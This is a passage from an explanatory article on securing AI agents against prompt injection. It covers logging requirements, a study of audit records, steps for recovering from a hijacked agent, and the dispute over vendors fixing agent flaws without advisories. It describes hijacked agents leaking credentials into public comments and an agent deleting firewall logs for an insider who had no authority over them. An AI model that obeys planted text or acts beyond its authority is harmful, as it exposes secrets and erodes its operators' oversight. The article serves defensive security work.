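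One scenario in the guidance involves an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no authority over those logs. Under the guidance, a person would review any request to delete logs before the agent acted on it, and agents would run in environments where they can't write to logs. The second measure is stronger because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment.

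For moderately risky actions, the guidance suggests having several agents approve the action, plus a person when the stakes are high. Using several agents adds little protection if they all read the same planted text, or if one relies on another's finding, as in Tenet's Sentry demonstration.

Limiting agents to low-risk tasks would exclude many that deploy software or repair live systems. The limit is a precaution that isn't based on measurements, and the guidance includes no experiments on how well its recommendations work. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice for individuals after an agent acted unexpectedly with no attacker involved.

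### What a log must record

After a hijacking, an investigator has to find the attacker's text, the runs that read it and everything those runs changed or disclosed. Many agent logs record only tool calls, so they can show that an agent posted a comment but may omit the cause. In a config-file attack, for example, the harness loads the attacker's file before the model calls any tool, so these logs don't record that step.

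The agent's account name doesn't help much either. The joint guidance warns that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the logs can look legitimate because the agent had permission for each action. To reconstruct the attack, the log needs to record:

- the source of each piece of text that entered the prompt, including configuration files and the agent's memory, with the version and author where known;
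- which earlier text contributed to each summary, stored memory or message to another agent;
- each tool call with its full arguments, its result, the time and the credential that it used;
- who approved an action, exactly what they approved and how often the harness carried it out;
- where output went, such as a public comment, a cache or a later job.

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Deep Shah and Nehal Kathrotia of Google measured how much such records help. They ran 240 simulated tasks and introduced a fault into half of them, such as a planted instruction, a reused approval or an incomplete recovery. In the faulty runs, their program identified the step that caused the fault 16.7% of the time with tool-call logs alone, 98.3% with full records, and 48.3% with full records minus the links between pieces of text.

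The faults closely matched what the researchers had designed their records to capture, so 98.3% is probably too optimistic for a real investigation. The comparison still supports recording where text came from. Leaving approvals out of the logs also makes monitoring less accurate. The paper cites a study in which a monitor flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps.

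The harness should write these records, since a hijacked model may misreport what it read. The harness can also make tampering evident with a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one. If somebody alters or removes an old record, the later hashes no longer match. The chain doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the harness, or an administrator who can rewrite the whole chain, so a copy should go to a separate system. Copies are also necessary because GitHub deletes hosted runners after each job and old logs after a set period.

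### Secrets in the logs

A complete log contains whatever the agent read, including passwords and network details. In the attack on Anthropic's review action, the stolen credentials appeared in the run's log as well as in the public comment. An operator who improves logging without restricting access to the logs can therefore give attackers another place to steal from.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing most identifiers as keyed hashes, fingerprints that require a secret key to compute. An ordinary hash of a host name gives weak protection, because an attacker can hash likely names until one matches. Full text goes into an encrypted store with restricted access, and the main log only points to it. Investigators can then trace an attack without opening every document. Some people must still have access to the full text, since a hash can't show what the attacker wrote.

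This arrangement also keeps the main log small. In the experiment, records without the full text averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand. According to the joint guidance, agents' long reasoning records can be repetitive and hard to search, so keeping everything in one log may slow an investigation.

If an operator asks another agent to analyse the incident, that agent may read the planted instructions in the stored text and be hijacked too. It should therefore have no valuable credentials and no way to change the systems under investigation.

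### Recovering from a hijacked agent

The joint guidance tells organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, but doesn't specify the order of the steps. The incidents at Cline and elsewhere suggest the following order.

1. **Stop the agent and whatever starts it.** Cancelling one run isn't enough if a stranger can start another by opening an issue. The operator should disable the workflow, and also pause later jobs that use its output or its cache, such as a nightly release. Logs and suspicious files need copying before anyone deletes a machine.

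2. **Revoke and replace credentials.** The list should include everything the agent could have read, such as cloud logins saved on disk and the values a job uses to prove its identity, as well as the repository's stored secrets. It should also include credentials in any later job that the attacker could have reached. The operator has to revoke each one with the service that issued it, because deleting a stored copy may leave the credential valid. The old credential should then fail when somebody tests it. Cline deleted the wrong npm token, and an attacker used the one that still worked eight days after Khan's disclosure. Replacements should stay out of the pipeline until the next step is complete, or a tampered cache could expose them too.

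3. **Check what the attacker may have left behind.** It is usually safer to delete a cache than to search it for changes, since a pipeline can build it again. The operator should compare published packages with versions built from reviewed source code, withdraw any that differ and tell the people who installed them. Instruction files, agent memories, plugins and workflow files also need checking, because a later run may load them.

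4. **Rebuild and restart.** A machine that the attacker controlled should be replaced with one built from trusted files. The operator then closes the original route, tests the fix on a private copy with the attacker's text and gives the agent its new credentials. Any other workflow with the same weakness needs the same repair.

Starting a new session is safer than rewinding the agent's conversation, because some model servers keep intermediate calculations from earlier text to answer faster. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports research on openly downloadable models in which calculations left over from a cancelled step changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the cancelled text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the stored state fixed every case. The problem affects only agents whose server keeps a session's state after the cancellation.

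Some effects of an attack have no technical remedy. Deleting a public comment doesn't remove an attacker's copy of it, and replacing credentials doesn't help with leaked system information. The operator can still more closely monitor the devices that the leaked information describes.

### The dispute over fixes without advisories

An operator can't begin any of this without knowing that an agent was exposed. After the Comment and Control attacks, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that none of the vendors (Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which owns GitHub) had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security tools use to track a flaw. Anthropic had received Guan's report on the Claude flaw in October 2025 and paid the bounty in November, months before Guan made the flaw public.

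Projects that pin a version are the most likely to miss a silent fix. Anthropic's example workflow loads the action from its main branch, so projects that copied it would receive changes automatically. A project that had pinned the action to an older commit would keep running the old code, and without a CVE, a vulnerability scanner had nothing to report.

The vendors did not treat these as ordinary flaws that could be completely fixed. Anthropic warns in the *Claude Code Security Reviewer* documentation that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It tells projects to require approval for all outside contributors. GitHub called the Copilot problem a known architectural limitation, and Google responded by adding instructions to its agent's prompt. The Next Web points out that the industry has no agreed method for disclosing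 flaws in AI agents.

There is a reasonable case for treating prompt injection differently from ordinary software vulnerabilities. An ordinary advisory identifies a safe version, but no version of these agents could be guaranteed to ignore every planted instruction. Calling a partial fix complete could give users false confidence.

That is a reason to word an advisory carefully, but not to omit it. Anthropic had blocked a specific command, so the older version was more exposed than the newer one. An advisory could have said so and warned that other attacks might still work. A warning in the documentation reaches people who are setting up the tool, but those who installed it months earlier may never see it. The Next Web goes too far in saying the flaws have already been exploited in the wild, because it gives no example of an attack on a real victim using any of the three.

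Vendors were more open about the flaws that Novee presented in August 2026. Anthropic assigned a CVE and Google published an advisory. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that OpenAI documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. These flaws were easier to describe as software errors because they involved approved commands, ignored restrictions and shared files. Comment and Control was also partly a software problem, because the harness gave the same agent a stranger's text, powerful tools and secrets. An advisory could have identified that configuration even if nobody could fix the model's behaviour.
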